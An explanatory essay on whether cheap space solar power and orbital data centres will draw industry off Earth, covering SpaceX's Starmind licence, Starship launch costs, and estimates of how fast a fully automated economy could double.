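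Stone thinks the leader could use its advantage against its rival. In his simulation of two competing swarms, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years, a gap that a head start of about a year and a half would produce. It could use that energy for lasers or missiles. It could also build collectors closer to the Sun to shade its rival's, which would push both sides inwards until their equipment overheated. The side with the better collectors would win that contest, so a latecomer with superior materials might beat the leader.

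### Whether anyone would let it happen

A four-year head start requires rivals who either don't notice or don't respond. Kokotajlo doubts that capable rivals would do nothing for even one year. Stone replied that the leader in space need not be the leader on Earth. He argued that a weaker country could put everything into a swarm while stronger countries spent their resources competing with each other, and that the stronger countries' growth on Earth would matter little in the end. He made one exception, saying he would be scared of somebody else's superintelligence on Earth if his own swarm were run by human-level AI.

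He also thinks the builder might be able to hide the project. Collectors a few millimetres thick would be almost invisible from Earth if they stayed edge-on to it, and astronomers already struggle to find asteroids hundreds of metres across. A company could work on an asteroid on the far side of the Sun, or keep its collectors beside the mine and say that they powered the drills. Stone gives hiding only about a 20% chance of working, and thinks that even then it wouldn't work for long.

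Even that may be generous. David T, another commenter in the thread with Kokotajlo, objected that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist and that the people working on its parts are scattered and short of money. He compared the gap between their work and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing that gap quickly, he argued, would take a coordinated research effort larger than the Apollo programme, "the opposite of discreet". Transformative AI would reduce the number of people who had to know, since much of the design work could happen inside a data centre, but it would not hide the test flights, the failed prototypes or the launch of the seed.

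The collectors would also be physically hard to hide. After four years of growth from one square kilometre, they would have as much area as the face of an asteroid ten kilometres across. To avoid being seen, they would all have to stay edge-on to every telescope, including any that rivals had placed elsewhere in the solar system. Equipment hidden behind the Sun would need a relay to communicate with Earth by radio.

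Rivals would more plausibly respond slowly because they misjudged the threat than because they didn't know about it. In Stone's example, asteroid mining openly becomes an ordinary industry, one or two companies come to dominate it, and one of them starts using its output to build solar panels that power more mining. Its equipment and its claims to asteroids give it a lead of about five years. Rivals could watch all of this and still have trouble saying when the company had become a threat. They might also have no legal way to stop it. American law lets companies own what they mine in space, although many lawyers argue that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation also covers mining. Stone can find no rule against collecting sunlight in orbit around the Sun.

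## The view that cheap solar power will draw industry into orbit within years

A company can use solar power in space without mining asteroids, by building collectors on Earth and launching them, as long as it has a use for the power that doesn't require moving heavy goods to and from orbit. Running AI is one such use, because a data centre can receive questions and send answers by radio or laser. An orbital steelworks, by contrast, would have to launch its ore to make a product that sells for less than a dollar a kilogram. So the people who expect industry to start moving into orbit within a few years are mostly talking about computing.

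Forethought quotes Musk as saying early in 2026 that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two or three years. His main reason is sunlight. In some low orbits, a satellite stays above the line between day and night, and its panels receive 1,361 watts per square metre about 95% of the time. A panel at a good site on the ground receives about 1,000 watts per square metre at noon, and night, cloud and low sun reduce its average output to about 30% of the maximum. The panel in orbit therefore produces roughly four times as much energy (Forethought gives a range of three to five), and it needs no batteries to keep computers running overnight.

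Supporters also expect building in orbit to be quicker. In many parts of the United States a new data centre may wait up to five years for a grid connection, and neighbours often object, whereas a satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies and can then keep launching under one licence. But a company on the ground can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating its own power, which reduces orbit's advantage. Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, got its Memphis data centre running in 122 days.

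Launch is the obvious obstacle, because at the current price of about $1,500 per kilogram nobody would put a data centre in orbit to save money. Starcloud, a startup that flew an Nvidia H100 chip on a 60-kilogram test satellite in 2025, wants to dock computing modules of about 40 megawatts to a central spine with a large solar array. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) contrasts Starcloud's figure of $30 per kilogram for launch with the $500 that its chief executive cited in March. Forethought considers the startup's published costs too optimistic.

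### SpaceX's plans

In early 2026 SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to launch up to a million orbiting data centres. The first page of the application refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse. SpaceX replied in March with its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), and on 25 November the FCC licensed the constellation, which is called Starmind. David (2026) reported in *SpaceX "Starmind" Constellation* that it is the first data-centre constellation the United States has authorised, and that the FCC is still reviewing proposals from other companies.

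The licence is a weak guide to what SpaceX will build. Canales, who used to work at Viasat, points out that SpaceX posts no bond and has until November 2033 to launch its first satellite. SpaceX must have all one million satellites in orbit by 2040, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026).

SpaceX intends to go much faster and launch its first AI satellites in the third quarter of 2027. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, also reported that computing in orbit might arrive that year. The first model, AI1, is the satellite with the 70-metre wingspan. A factory called Gigasat would reach an output of 1 gigawatt a year by late 2027 and perhaps 100 by 2030. SpaceX also wants to build satellite factories on the Moon. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia unveiled a space version of its Vera Rubin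 computing platform, which it designed with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

At AI1's average of 120 kilowatts, a million satellites would run 120 gigawatts of computing, so a factory working at the 2030 rate would use up the licence in about fourteen months. It would build more than 800,000 satellites a year, over 300 times as many as Starlink launched in 2025. To reach that rate from 1 gigawatt a year, output would have to double about every four or five months. SpaceX has been more guarded with investors, warning them that computing in orbit was unproven and might never become commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Via Satellite (2026).

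Other projects are smaller or at an earlier stage. Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would fly tight clusters of laser-linked satellites carrying the company's AI chips. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation already has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit.

### Where Starship stands

SpaceX's plan depends on Starship, and so would any rival's plan to put large amounts of computing in orbit soon. Forethought judges that competing rockets are three to five years behind. China's Long March 9, designed to lift 150 tonnes, about as much as Starship, is unlikely to fly before 2030.

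Starship has now reached orbit twice. The first time, in September, one of the ship's six engines shut down during ascent, and a SpaceX commentator had already announced that the flight would stay suborbital when controllers changed their minds (Foust, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026). On the next flight, in mid-November, the ship released 26 Starlink satellites and returned after 22 and a half hours to the launch tower, whose mechanical arms caught it. This was the first catch of a ship (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). The booster was also meant to return to the tower, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico because of a low-fuel alarm.

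SpaceX has caught boosters on three flights and reflown them on two occasions, but it has yet to show that it can turn either stage of Starship around quickly, according to Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*. Musk nonetheless wants 10,000 launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour.

That target is about what Gigasat would need. At 70 watts per kilogram, SpaceX's figure for AI1, a Starship carrying 150 tonnes would lift 10.5 megawatts. Lifting 100 gigawatts a year would therefore take about 9,500 launches. Canales calculates that regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 a year across three sites. Those could lift about 1.5 gigawatts, enough for Gigasat's 2027 goal but far short of its 2030 goal.

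The 70 watts per kilogram is itself ambitious. By Forethought's figures, the panels on the newest Starlinks weigh 11 kilograms for each kilowatt they produce when new, and radiators would add 3 to 6 more. At 70 watts per kilogram, AI1 would have to fit everything, including the computers, into 14 kilograms per kilowatt, so SpaceX will need much lighter panels. These look feasible, since a stripped-down design in the same study weighs about half as much, but the satellites could easily turn out heavier than planned.

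### What reuse does to the price

Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse modelled the costs for Forethought in May 2026. They assume that a Starship costs $90 million to build, $60 million of it for the booster, and that each flight costs up to $5 million to operate. The price of launch then depends mostly on how often the booster and the upper stage are each reused.

| | Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per flight | Cost per kg |
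|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 1 | 1 | $95 million | $475 |
| Booster reused | 10 | 1 | $41 million | $228 |
| Both reused, early | 10 | 10 | $14 million | $93 |
| Both reused, as with Falcon | 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | $51 |
| Better than Falcon | 50 | 50 | $4.8 million | $32 |
| Best case | 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | $19 |

Fuel and ground operations set a floor of about $13 per kilogram. The record of SpaceX's smaller Falcon rocket gives some indication of how far down the table Starship might get. Falcon's best booster has flown more than 30 times and a typical one about 15, but its upper stage is thrown away on every flight. Starship's upper stage has to survive re-entry at over 1,400°C, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem". As of December 2026, SpaceX is somewhere between the first two rows and has caught one upper stage, which it can inspect.

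These are also SpaceX's own costs, excluding development spending and profit. Google or Starcloud would pay SpaceX's price, and SpaceX would have little reason to charge $50 per kilogram if nobody else could launch for less than $500. Cheap launch could make orbital computing profitable for SpaceX years before it was profitable for anyone else.

### What a gigawatt would cost

Parrack and Moorhouse give three launch prices at which orbit would start to compete with Earth on cost. Below about $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost less than the best off-grid solar power on Earth. At around $100, a whole data centre would cost about the same in either place. At around $50, orbital power would cost between $25 and $45 per megawatt-hour, less than any source now available on the ground.

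The first threshold is easy to reconstruct. To supply one kilowatt continuously for five years, panels like Starlink's would cost about $1,200 and weigh 17.6 kilograms, including extra area because cheap silicon cells lose around 8% of their output each year in orbit. An off-grid plant on Earth, with solar panels, twelve hours of batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather, would cost about $5,590. The launch price at which the two are equal is

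($5,590 − $1,200) / 17.6 kg ≈ $250 per kg

But this calculation spreads the whole cost of the ground plant over only five years, although solar panels on Earth last for decades. If the owner spread the cost over 20 years, paid 8% interest and replaced the batteries after ten, the threshold would fall to about $80. A ground plant with several days of batteries and no gas turbine would cost $20,300, which would raise the original threshold from $250 to nearly $1,100. So the threshold depends heavily on what sort of plant a company would otherwise build and how long it would keep it.

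Parrack and Moorhouse's comparison of whole data centres is more reliable, because in it they spread the cost of ground buildings and power plants over 20 years. The figures are for one gigawatt over five years.

| | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| Earth, off-grid, solar and batteries | 42.5 |
| Earth, off-grid, solar and gas | 36.8 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 |
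| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 |

Every row includes $25.6 billion for computing hardware, so even free launches and free satellites would save no more than 30% compared with the cheapest option on Earth. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, the saving is 5%, well within the error of any such estimate. At $50 it is 18%, which is attractive but too small to make operators abandon the world's existing data centres. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume that engineers can make the equipment 17% and 54% lighter than the equipment used on the ground.

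Other analysts are less favourable to computing in orbit. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, which put it at between one and a half and more than three times the cost of computing on Earth. The price of launch may explain much of the disagreement, though nobody disputes that computing in orbit is expensive today. In Forethought's slower scenario, each kilowatt takes about 41 kilograms of satellite, so at $1,500 per kilogram, launch alone would cost $62 billion per gigawatt, more than any ground-based data centre in the table.

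### Heat

Many people first object that computers are hard to cool in a vacuum. With no air to carry heat away, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating infrared light, and the International Space Station's radiators shed only about 13 watts per kilogram. Canales lists cooling among his reasons for expecting a pilot fleet at most.

Forethought makes a good case that the station is a poor guide. Its radiators date from the 1990s, and ammonia leaves them at about −40°C. Warmer radiators would shed far more heat from the same area, because radiation rises steeply with temperature, and chips tolerate coolant at 40°C or more. A white panel at 20°C, radiating from both faces, emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs about 137 from the Sun and Earth, for a net loss of 633 watts per square metre. This calculation undercounts infrared from Earth, which white paint absorbs well, but correcting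 it lowers the result by about 8%. If the panel and its plumbing weigh 3.6 kilograms per square metre, the system sheds 175 watts per kilogram. Thinner panels at 40°C would shed 360 watts per kilogram.

An AI1 satellite would need around 190 square metres of the cooler panel, which is large but not absurd for a machine 70 metres across. On these assumptions, radiators make up 2% to 5% of the total cost, less than cooling costs on Earth.

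Nobody has flown radiators like these at close to this scale. NASA's ground tests of carbon panels imply about 90 watts per kilogram for a whole system. In Parrack and Moorhouse's worst case, radiators make up 60% of a satellite's mass, which would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram but only $1.7 billion at $50. Heavy radiators are therefore affordable if launches become cheap, and without cheap launches orbit can't compete whatever the radiators weigh.

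### Chips that nobody can replace

Hardware failure is a harder problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians can replace broken parts on the ground, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken, and the solar panels and radiators that served it go unused.

Parrack and Moorhouse assume that 9% of chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience. After five years, 0.91⁵, or 62%, of the original chips would still work. To account for the failures, they add 38% to the cost of launch and of everything in the satellite except the chips. They exclude the chips because, they argue, an operator on Earth would have to buy the same replacements. The table above includes the 38% increase.

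The true rate in orbit could be lower, because there is no dust or humidity, or much higher. Radiation is the main worry, and the model includes no losses from it. This seems reasonable for the orbits Parrack and Moorhouse have in mind, which are 500 to 600 kilometres up. Google fired protons at one of its AI chips and found no permanent failure at doses below about 20 times what a shielded satellite at 550 kilometres would receive in five years. However, the memory began to malfunction at under three times the five-year dose.

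SpaceX, however, proposes higher orbits, from 500 to 1,002 kilometres, and Canales notes that nearly all the satellites would fly above 600. At 800 kilometres the radiation dose is roughly ten times larger, and Forethought estimates that chips there would probably start to degrade within a year or two, even with shielding. Extra shielding might solve this at modest cost, since the chips are worth far more than the metal around them. SpaceX could instead fly the satellites lower, which is easier under the current licence because the FCC has accepted its plan for limiting debris only below 600 kilometres. But fitting a million satellites into the lower orbits would be difficult.

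Training a large model would also be hard to split across satellites, because thousands of chips must synchronise at every step and existing laser links between satellites carry far too little data for that. Google hopes to reach one or two terabits per second by flying satellites close together, but even that might be too little. Answering users' requests is much easier to divide up, so orbiting data centres would probably start with that.

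### How soon

Parrack and Moorhouse outline a slow and a fast path. In the slow one, SpaceX doesn't achieve rapid reuse until mid-2030. In 2031, 18 Starships, each flying once every six days, make 1,095 launches that carry only about 4 gigawatts of computing.

In the fast scenario, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse in 2027, builds two more rocket factories by the end of that year and has at least 48 Starships by early 2028. Each can fly about once a day, and the growing fleet makes more than 10,000 launches a year. Up to 100 gigawatts of computing is running in orbit by the end of 2030. Starship has already met the scenario's first condition by starting to deploy the new Starlinks in 2026. The next condition is much harder to meet, and regulators would have to permit many times more launches.

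They forecast that orbit will probably hold no meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could plausibly take much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. They suspect that by then a shortage of chips would limit construction more than a shortage of rockets.

The forecast assumes no transformative AI. It describes an economy in which human workers build the rockets and power stations and permits take as long as they do now, so its dates don't carry over directly to a world of self-replicating machines. Robots could build Starships faster and perhaps repair satellites in orbit, which would avoid much of the loss from failed chips. But they could also cover deserts with solar panels, which would weaken the original reason for moving industry into orbit.

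Cheaper chips would favour orbit more clearly. If computing hardware cost a tenth as much and nothing else changed, the saving from launching at $50 per kilogram would grow from 18% to 47%, because power and buildings would then make up most of the cost. But machines that made chips that cheaply would probably make batteries and power stations cheaply too.

### What would still come from Earth

Suppose SpaceX reaches its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of satellite power a year. If satellites last five years, as Starlinks do, the fleet would stop growing at 500 gigawatts, because every new satellite would then replace an old one. That would be 5,000 times Starlink's present power, but less than 3% of the world's current energy supply. To match that supply with satellites from Earth, SpaceX would have to launch about a thousand Starships a day, indefinitely.

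Satellites don't make more satellites, so a fleet of orbital data centres built in Texas extends Earth's industry rather than giving space an industry of its own. The fleet could still shift power between countries, particularly if one company controlled the only cheap way to reach it.

They could, however, pay for the rockets that off-Earth industry needs to start. At $100 per kilogram, putting a 1,000-tonne seed into low orbit would cost $100 million, compared with $1.5 billion today. Getting it from there to the Moon or an asteroid would cost more.

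Such an industry would begin with the factories that SpaceX proposes to build on the Moon. In Forethought's most cautious case, panels and radiators make up roughly half the mass of a satellite, so a lunar factory that made only those parts would let each rocket from Earth support about twice as much power. The chips would still have to come from Earth, and so would any machinery the factory couldn't make.

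## How fast automated industry could grow on Earth, and the case that it would not

How fast industry could grow on Earth matters even if industry in space eventually overtakes it, because a factory on the Moon would depend on Earth for chips and machinery for years. Faster growth on Earth would allow more rockets and a larger first shipment of equipment, but it would also give Earth a bigger lead before industry in space began.

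Damon Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate so far. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, assuming no new technology other than AGI. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. The calculations appear in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

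### What the tables record

Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they bought and from whom. The Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into input-output tables, which list how much of every other industry's products each industry uses. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, cover the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The latest detailed set is for 2017 and divides the economy into about 400 industries. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

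The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

An industry's output can go to four uses at home: other industries use it up, it replaces worn-out equipment, it becomes new equipment, or people consume it. Binder first sets consumption and foreign trade to zero, to see how fast an economy could grow if it put everything into expansion. That leaves

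x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of every industry's annual output and g is the growth rate. A contains the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the equipment it must replace each year, and K the equipment it needs to have installed. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest g that an economy like this can sustain, along with the mix of industries that achieves it. (In the language of linear algebra, 1/g is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹K.)

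### An economy of steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Every machine contains 2 tonnes of steel. A machine in a mill makes 2 tonnes of steel a year, a machine in a workshop builds 2 machines a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

An economy with 90 machines grows fastest with 60 in mills and 30 in workshops. The mills then make 120 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 60 machines that the workshops can build. Nine of those replace worn-out machines and the other 51 are growth, a rate of 57% a year. Compounding continuously at that rate, the economy doubles in about 15 months. With an even split, steel would run short, the workshops would stand idle half the time, and growth would fall to 40%.

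If each machine needs an operator and the economy has 90 workers, nobody can run the 51 extra machines, so there is no point in building them. Binder thinks the real economy is in a similar position. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

Robots remove that limit, but building them slows growth. If building a robot takes a tenth as much steel and workshop time as building a machine, and every machine needs one robot, growth falls from 57% to 51% and the doubling time rises to about 16 months. If a robot took as much as a whole machine, the doubling time would rise to three years.

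Binder adds robots to the real tables in the same way, giving each industry extra equipment in proportion to its wage bill. He assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 to make and, by working around the clock, replaces about four full-time workers. At a wage of $30 an hour, the body earns back its cost in six weeks. The robot's brain runs in a data centre, where a $425,000 server and its share of the building replace about 130 workers. The number of workers replaced by a server depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude.

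### About a year

Binder's results depend on how many hours a week the machines run. The table shows the doubling times in months, and each row adds an assumption to those in the rows above it.

| | Present hours | Wartime hours | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel cost twice as much | 16 | 12 | 7 |
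| Delays in delivery and construction | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the second and third columns, because robots can work through the night but furnaces and cutting tools still need downtime. With everything except consumption included, this gives a doubling time of 9 to 14 months.

Delays slow growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and machinery while producing nothing. In the economy of steel and machines, a six-month wait to install each new machine would raise the doubling time from 15 months to 19. Binder assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six for buildings in his table. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. If he raises the waits to six months for equipment and two years for buildings, the economy still doubles in about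 18 months on wartime hours, before he accounts for harder mining.

Consumption makes a bigger difference. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the supply of goods reaching people would double every 20 months. That figure looks favourable, since it implies that the economy would double in ten months if it reinvested everything. The last row of the table, which uses a standard economic model of how much people save, gives a doubling time of 26 months on wartime hours and three years on present ones.

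The results so far also assume that the economy runs mostly on fossil fuels. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing it with coal would severely damage the climate. Assuming wartime working hours and no delays, switching to solar panels and batteries at projected 2030 costs lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, because making panels takes a lot of equipment relative to the power they produce. Binder's overall estimate of the doubling time without fossil fuels is closer to two years than one. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the four hours of battery storage assumed in this calculation are far too little, and Binder agreed, so two years may be optimistic with today's solar technology.

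Binder finds similar results outside the United States. Excluding robot costs, he finds doubling times of 1.0 years for France, 1.4 for Japan and 1.8 for Germany. He couldn't find reliable data for China, but expects its industry to double somewhat faster because it uses more labour and less equipment.

All these figures are maximum rates for an economy already organized for growth. In that economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% in America today. Leontief's successful forecast was for five years ahead, in an economy that kept roughly the same mix of industries, so it is only modest evidence that the method works for such a different one.

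### Four years to the first doubling

Binder models the rearrangement separately, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A computer program finds the fastest route from today's economy to the fastest-growing mix without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. In the model, full automation is available from the first day, but almost no robots exist at the start.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because these industries start so small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries. They already make up a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare output to redirect towards them, and power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder uses utilities to measure the economy's size because everything requires energy. This measure also suits a comparison, in watts, with industry in space.

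| Years until utilities output reaches | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Wartime hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures include no construction delays. If new equipment takes half a year to come into use and half of output is invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years at wartime hours and the second takes another 2.3. If the delay is a year and 30% of output is invested, the first doubling would take nearly seven years.

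Scrapping existing buildings and equipment would hardly help. The United States has about $50 trillion worth, but most of it is still in use or is housing, which is no use for building factories. Even unrealistically efficient recycling would save the planner only a few months. Forced saving also stops helping once investment reaches about 70% of output, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

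Even with an annual doubling time, Earth's power supply would not double in the first year after transformative AI, because growth would be slow for about the first four years. During that time, Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise as investors compete for machinery, and factories may even hire more people. An economy that had already built many robots would get through this stage sooner.

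### Below a year

The annual figure assumes that robots do exactly what people did, in the same factories, so it includes spending on things only people need. Mining companies, for example, buy lunch for their workers, lease offices for their managers and drive trucks with cabs. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes these costs, which shortens the doubling time to between nine and ten months after allowing for construction delays.

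Binder then considers less durable equipment. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when the economy doubles every few decades. But if the economy doubles every year, it will have grown a billionfold by the time the machine wears out, so the machine's later years of service are worth almost nothing. Flimsier machines would leave more material for building others.

Older production methods could also become useful again. Over seven decades American industry has replaced workers with equipment, so each worker produces more but each dollar of equipment produces less. Binder calculates that the economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. A mill with fifty workers and little machinery would suit an economy where robots did the work for about 8% of a human wage. When he gives the model methods from five different years, it uses those from 1947 for much of its heavy industry.

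Combining these changes, he arrives at a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time. He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, such as offices. The estimate also assumes that AI eliminates all permit delays for factories, which is a political assumption rather than a technical one.

*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Rose Hadshar, May 2025) bases its figure of about a year on two estimates. Their agreement with Binder makes the arithmetic more credible but does less to support the premise, because all these estimates assume full automation.

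They expect the doubling time to shorten as industry gains experience. Many products get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage, known as the learning rate, each time their cumulative production doubles. If something similar applies to the time robots take to copy themselves, the total time for many doublings depends heavily on the learning rate. Here industry starts with a doubling time of one year and doubles thirteen times, which would raise world energy use to the level of all sunlight striking Earth.

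| Fall in doubling time with each doubling | Years for thirteen doublings | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 1 year |
| 10% | 7.5 | 3 months |
| 20% | 4.7 | 20 days |
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.5 days |

A 20% learning rate is ordinary for manufactured goods, but it describes costs, and prices can fall without reducing the time a factory takes to copy itself. For example, builders' experience with pouring concrete doesn't make it set faster.

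Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on growth, and conclude that very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. One commenter on their essay thought this too slow and gave duckweed as an example. Binder notes that the fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions. But these organisms can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or move energy across a continent, so they are a poor model for an industrial economy.

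A commenter on the third part of Binder's series suggested making the machines smaller. Most industrial processes run about five times faster when everything is a fifth of the size, so the commenter estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way, and the small machines would eventually have to be used to build full-sized ones.

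### A power system that lasts a year

Binder has since worked out how quickly a power supply could double with better technology. He chose solar because fossil fuel is limited and nuclear plants are big and slow to build. With help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, he designed the lightest solar power system that known physics seems to allow, assuming decades of engineering, for an economy in which copying the power supply matters more than making it last.

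Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because they are built heavy enough to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panels would be films that last one year and weigh about 100 grams per square metre, similar to the plastic sheeting farmers spread over soil. Machines would unroll them across the ground and staple them down. Each film would contain two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, with each layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

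A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film would turn a quarter of that into electricity, and dust and heat would reduce the result by a fifth, leaving 40 watts. Making a square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules, so

4.1 million joules / 40 watts ≈ 28 hours

The panel alone would take little more than a day to generate the energy used to make it. Wires, converters and batteries add much more time. A system that stores power overnight in iron-air batteries and sends it 1,000 kilometres would take 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it, well over half of which goes into electrical equipment such as cables and pylons.

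The factories that make all this also take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy that hardly matters, because a factory spreads the cost over decades of output. If the economy doubles in two weeks, most factories are only weeks old and have made very little, so each panel has to carry a much bigger share. For the same system, Binder represents this with a second term that rises with the growth rate g, measured per day:

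10.4g + 154g² = 1

The solution is g = 0.054 per day, which is a doubling time of 13 days. Without the factories, the doubling time would be about 7 days. It rises to 16 days after including the time spent waiting for materials to arrive, factories to be built and the Sun to rise on new panels.

| | Energy payback, days | Shortest doubling time, days |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 9 |
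| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 10 |
| Sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 23 |
| Sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 16 |

Energy storage speeds growth when power has to travel long distances, because a line that carries steady power needs less metal than one built for the midday peak. Even with a twelve-day delay at every step of the supply chain, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

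Parts of the design are speculative. The battery's key catalyst must last a year, but engineers have tested it for only hundreds of hours, and nobody mass-produces the double-layered perovskite cells. Claude estimated the size and build time of 36 kinds of plant. Binder compared the ten most important with today's industries and found most of them up to six times lighter, although he assumes trucks would do nineteen times better than today's. Using the equipment of today's factories throughout would raise the limit from 13 days to only 32.

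He calculates only the limit set by energy. He leaves out robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains and which he acknowledges might be harder to speed up. He estimates that if energy cost nothing but other industries kept their present equipment, an economy without human overheads would double in about five and a half months instead of seven. Cheap solar film would therefore add little to growth until machine tools and steelworks could also copy themselves much faster.

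### What economists expect

Few economists expect growth this fast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with good track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. That is above the official long-run forecast of 1.7%, but the economy would still take 28 years to double.

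The survey also described a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, according to figures quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026). At the 3.5% rate, output would take about 20 years to double, roughly twenty times as long as in Binder's model.

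The experts disagreed far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so these forecasts don't simply reflect doubts about AI. Only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts was between scenarios, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

Binder replies that economists usually reject the premise of full automation. He cites a well-known analysis by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, which assumed that AI's abilities would stay roughly at their 2023 level and estimated that AI would add about 1% to American output over ten years. Binder argues that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. He grants that it may not, but calls this a claim about technology rather than economics.

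The survey partly supports him. In the rapid scenario, economists still expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, so they can't have been imagining an economy with no use for workers. They were also forecasting GDP, which values goods at their prices. If robots made steel and machinery a thousand times more abundant, prices would collapse, and GDP would rise much less than tonnage. But they were asked to imagine AI that beats humans at most physical tasks, and they forecast about one extra percentage point of growth, so either they think the remaining tasks matter enormously or they didn't take the scenario seriously.

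The remaining tasks could still matter because when one part of an economy becomes very productive, spending shifts to the parts that don't, such as childcare and live music, and these hold back overall growth. Economists call this cost disease. Binder accepts that it is real but replies that expensive childcare doesn't stop factories from building more factories. To the worry that new ideas are getting harder to find, he replies that his calculation doesn't rely on any.

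A factory job that only humans can do would be a more serious obstacle. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do the remaining one. This argument works if most people could learn the task, but it is much weaker for a task like aligning the mirrors in a chip-printing machine, which few people can do and which takes years to learn.

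*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review from Epoch AI, took a position between the two camps. It examined nine objections to the idea that AI could speed up growth tenfold and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that such growth is plausible, but that nobody should yet be highly confident in it.

### Gearboxes and chips

Epoch AI has also studied whether anyone could build the robots fast enough. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

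If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, the first delay would be building factories to make them. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

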